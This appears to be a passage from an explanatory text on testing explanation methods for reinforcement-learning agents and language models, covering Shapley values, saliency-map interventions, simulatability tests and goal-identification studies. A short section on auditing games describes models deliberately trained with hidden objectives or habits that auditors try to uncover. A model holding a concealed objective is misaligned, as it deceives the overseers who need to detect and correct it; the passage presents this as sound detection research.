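Such a test is easier to interpret if the explanation method has already given right answers in a simpler case. The test also doesn't show whether the explanation helps the person who asked for it. An engineer would therefore first check the method against a known answer, then intervene, and then test whether the explanation helps people predict what the agent will do and find its faults.

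### Comparing with a known answer

In a small environment, researchers can calculate what an explanation should contain, as Juozapaitis and colleagues did in Cliffworld. Researchers can also write the agent's rule by hand and see whether the explanation method recovers it.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, describe a car that finds its way by road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. Two versions of the car follow these signs. Agent A uses only the direction, and turns at random if it can't see it. Agent B can use either the direction or the distance, and turns at random only if it sees neither.

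Their method gives each feature, meaning each thing the agent observes, a share of the credit for the turn. It uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. One reveals the features one at a time, notes how much each changes the result, and averages over every possible order:

credit for i = average of [v(features already revealed, plus i) − v(features already revealed)]

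Here v is the probability of turning right when only those features are visible. With nothing visible, both agents turn right with probability 0.5. For Agent A, revealing the direction raises this to 1 whether it is revealed first or second, so the direction gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0. For Agent B, whichever feature is revealed first raises the probability to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25. In both cases, the scores match the rule the agent follows.

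These calculations require knowing what the car does when it can't see a feature, which nobody knows for an ordinary trained network. Beechey and colleagues recommend a method that instead takes an average over the situations the agent meets. On this route, a distance of 10 miles always comes with an arrow pointing right, so anyone who knows the distance can work out the turn. The method therefore gives the distance a credit of 0.25 even for Agent A, which never uses the distance.

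Another method fills in the hidden features without regard to the visible ones. Agent A's distance then gets no credit, but the calculation has to include what the policy would do at a sign that points right and shows 2 miles. That sign is possible, but in other tasks such combinations may never occur, and the network's response to them may mean little. Beechey and colleagues therefore prefer the first method. They also warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms.

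Exact Shapley values are practical only for small tasks. A 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper has 16 features, which give 65,536 possible sets of visible features, and about 175,000 states. One explanation could therefore require more than 11 billion terms. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate the values instead. They prove that the best possible network would give exact values, but a real network may not, so its estimates need to be checked against known values.

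A method that works on a small grid can still fail on a large network. The known answer used to check an explanation also has to be about the agent, not just its surroundings. For the blackjack agent that learned from too little data, an explanation that gave the true odds would have been wrong about the agent, even though it described the game correctly.

### Actions, results and forecasts

Even correct Shapley values mislead someone who mistakes what they explain. Beechey and colleagues distinguish behaviour (the action the agent takes), outcomes (the return it gets as a result) and predictions (an estimate of that return, by the agent or an observer). The same features can get very different credit for each. These are the values for Agent A, using its known rule, if each move costs 1 point and arriving earns 10:

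| What the credit explains | Junction 1, direction | Junction 1, distance | Junction 2, direction | Junction 2, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn it took | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Return | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Estimate of the return | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the arrow determines the turn but doesn't affect the return, because both roads lead to the destination and are equally long. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Turning at random there would earn 4 points on average instead of 9, so the arrow accounts for the other 5. The distance affects neither the turn nor the return, but it helps an observer estimate the return, which is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

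Noughts and crosses shows how mixing these up produces a wrong answer. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and every position has an expected return of 0. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block the third square or lose. The Shapley values for the estimated return are 0 for all nine squares, since no square helps to predict a result that is always the same. Someone who took them as an explanation of the agent's move would conclude that nothing on the board influenced it. The Shapley values for the outcome are highest for the opponent's two marks, which are the reason the agent has to block.

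According to Beechey and colleagues, several earlier studies applied Shapley values to an agent's value function and so explained only its predictions, not its actions. This mistake is especially easy to make when the agent has a separate critic. In CoinRun, for example, the critic assigned value to reaching the wall, but the policy made the agent run straight through it.

### Changing what the explanation names

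Early researchers who used saliency maps rarely tested an explanation by changing the thing it named, such as a cyclist said to have made a car swerve. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation for the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. One of those three was tested only by repeating the maps over more runs of the game, and the other two by changing what the agent saw.

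Some claims were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what it does as a result. They tested three claims of this kind by changing the state of the game itself, not just the pixels.

The first was about Breakout, where players can knock a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball up behind them. A saliency map highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when the tunnel moved right. Because the highlight depended heavily on the tunnel's position, the map was poor evidence that the agent aimed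 at tunnels in general.

The other claims were about Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's character. When Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers, the agent did worse to varying degrees, usually because it died early. Yet the score's brightness on the map hardly changed. The agent evidently responded to the score, but the map did not show how.

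Enemies also seemed to get brighter on the saliency map as they approached the player, which would make sense if the agent watched for nearby threats. But measurements from 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their brightness. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting explanations but can't establish them.

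The same kind of test works for language models. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gemma-3-27B explained a function that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The researchers suspected that the parameter names, "max" and "min", had caused the error. When they renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 answers. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Language models answer partly at random, so comparing a single answer before and after the change would have proved little.

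Interventions can mislead. Blurring part of an image may change the network's output because the network wasn't trained on blurred images, not because the blurred object mattered. An edit can also change more than the engineer intended. For example, moving a cyclist further away also widens the gap that the car could drive through.

Tests that remove one reason at a time can miss a real one if the agent has a backup. If someone covers only the arrow on its sign, Agent B still turns right because of the distance, and if they cover only the distance, it turns right because of the arrow. These two tests would suggest that neither matters. Covering both shows that they do, and Shapley values divide the credit correctly because they include that case.

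### Predicting what the agent will do

An explanation can be true without helping the reader. Researchers measure an explanation's simulatability by asking someone to predict the agent's behaviour with and without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase test. A predictor first sees a question, the model's answer and a new question, and guesses how the model will answer the new one. The predictor then reads an explanation of the original answer and guesses again. If nothing else has changed, any improvement is due to the explanation.

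*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that, for every model it evaluated, the model's explanations of its own answers contained information useful for predicting its behavior in new situations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase test in which both people and language models make the predictions. It treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, which is reasonable if the new situations are different enough to expose a false explanation.

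Suppose someone explains Agent A's behaviour by saying that it turns right when the destination is 10 miles away and left when it is 2 miles away. A person who reads this can predict every turn on the route, so the explanation passes a simulatability test there. But if an engineer changes the first sign from 10 miles to 2 and leaves the arrow unchanged, Agent A still turns right, although the explanation predicts a left turn. Self-CTRL had a similar weakness when a rule about hacking and violence correctly predicted that the model would write an unrelated company policy.

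A predictor may also do well without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied tests in which a language model stands in for the human predictor. The predictor had to guess how another model would classify texts, such as whether it would label a biography as a dentist's or a surgeon's. The researchers chose texts so that the other model had classified half of them wrongly, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 50 per cent.

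On several datasets, predictors scored over 70 per cent after seeing only a description of the task. They must have guessed at least 40 per cent of the other model's mistakes, probably because language models are often confused by the same texts. Explanations added little. In one comparison, an explanation that associated dentists with "teeth" led to the same average score, 71.2 per cent, as one that was mostly about professors and doctorates. Explanations helped most clearly on a harder task, telling apart similar emotions such as anger and annoyance.

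Replacing the labels with names like "Class 0" means the predictor has to learn what they mean from the examples and explanations, but it also rewards explanations for revealing what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues made up an explanation that did only this, for instance by linking "Class 0" to "surgeon", and it beat every real method. They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline, using several language models as predictors, and testing more cases in which the model makes mistakes.

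The last recommendation applies to human predictors too. A competent driver could predict most of a self-driving car's actions without an explanation, so the test should include situations where the car does something a good driver would not.

### Finding a planted fault

Engineers often want an explanation because they suspect something is wrong. A researcher can test whether an explanation helps by building a fault into an agent and seeing whether people find the fault more often with the explanation than without it. For example, a researcher could train a self-driving car to brake for blue vans, then ask two groups of engineers what is wrong with it, showing the explanation to only one group.

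For language models, researchers call such tests auditing games. They train a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and an auditor, which can itself be a language model, has to uncover it. Karvonen and colleagues chose three tools that had helped auditors in these games. All three describe a model's internal activity, one of them in ordinary sentences. The researchers then had a language model use the tools to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. This behaviour had turned up in answers to real users' prompts, rather than being planted through training.

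None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the sentence-writing tool explicitly described one as the cause of the other only 0.6 per cent of the time.

The narrow training that creates a planted fault may make it easier to find than a natural one. The tasks also differed, since one can find a strange habit without knowing what triggers it. So although success with planted faults is encouraging, an engineer can't assume that the same tool will explain a natural fault.

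### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) used a similar design for game-playing agents in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive, while the fourth lost points for every moment it survived. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its decisions. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

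| Explanation | Correct | Answers given confidently | Correct among confident answers | Rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Summary of the rewards it expects | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

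"Confidently" here covers people who said they were confident or very confident. Only the videos worked clearly better than guessing for all four goals. The reward summaries did so only for the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified half the time, probably because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal.

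People judged their own accuracy poorly. They rated their understanding of the next-action descriptions almost as highly as their understanding of the videos, although they answered correctly about half as often with the descriptions. When they were very confident about a goal after reading one of these descriptions, they were right only 21 per cent of the time. The reward summaries came second for accuracy but had the lowest ratings.

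These results do little to explain why the agent made a particular move. The videos show what an agent did in a similar situation, so people may have recognised its goal from its behaviour without learning anything about how it chooses. The researchers also treated the training reward as the right answer, but an agent may have learned a different goal. This matters less here than in CoinRun, because the researchers did not change the game after training. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that four questions per explanation is not many, that some participants found the instructions confusing and that the survey had no attention checks after the introduction.

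### Ratings and results

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should judge explanations mainly by what people can do with them. A rating of an explanation measures someone's opinion, which may depend on how the question is worded and who answers it. It can't show whether the explanation would help an engineer fix an agent. The user studies by Anderson and by Septon tested what people could do with explanations, with mixed results.

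Gyevnar and Towers compare several tasks for testing explanations. People's predictions of the agent's next action are easy to mark, but the action may be obvious, and a run of correct guesses is weak evidence that someone understands an agent that takes thousands of steps. Asking people to identify the agent's overall goal covers a longer period but requires training several agents. Asking what the agent will try to do over the next few steps might be more useful to an engineer, but there is no agreed way to determine the right answer. Researchers can also ask what would have to change for the agent to act differently, which is the closest of these tasks to an intervention.

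They recommend always including a group that gets no explanation. In some studies, that group could instead get a plain description of the agent's next action, to test whether people need anything more. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, the saliency maps did no better than the next-action descriptions, which can serve as this kind of baseline.

Ratings are still useful because people may not adopt an explanation they dislike. Comparing people's confidence with their accuracy can also reveal a dangerous explanation, since someone who is confidently wrong about a car may be worse off than someone who knows they have no explanation.

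*XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that relying too much on human evaluation can reward explanations for being persuasive, whether or not they are accurate. It uses automatic measures of fidelity and stability instead. This is a strong objection to asking people to rate explanations, but a weaker one to testing people on questions with right answers, where a persuasive but misleading explanation should lower their scores. Automatic measures are cheaper and can be used to reject false explanations early, but they can't show that an engineer will understand a true explanation.

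### Matching the check to the question

Prediction and fault-finding tests show whether people can use an explanation, whichever sense of "why" they had in mind. The best test of whether it is true depends on what they were asking:

| Question about the swerve | Check to rely on | How to run it | What a pass can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the car expect swerving to achieve? | Change the expected result | Compare any forecasts with known values in a small environment. Then close the exit or clear the crate, keep everything else the same, and see whether the car still swerves. If it chooses by using forecasts, change the forecast directly. | Another goal that would lead to the same actions in every test |
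| Which training experiences made swerving likely? | Retrain without them | Train several cars without those experiences and several without a random set of the same size. To test the method itself, plant a known cause in the training data and see whether the method finds it. | Similar experiences elsewhere in the data that would have taught the same habit |
| Which inputs and computations produced the swerve? | Change the input or the internal activity | Remove the cyclist from the scene, or edit the part of the network that represents the cyclist. Repeat the test with other suspected causes removed at the same time. | A cause that nobody thought to change |
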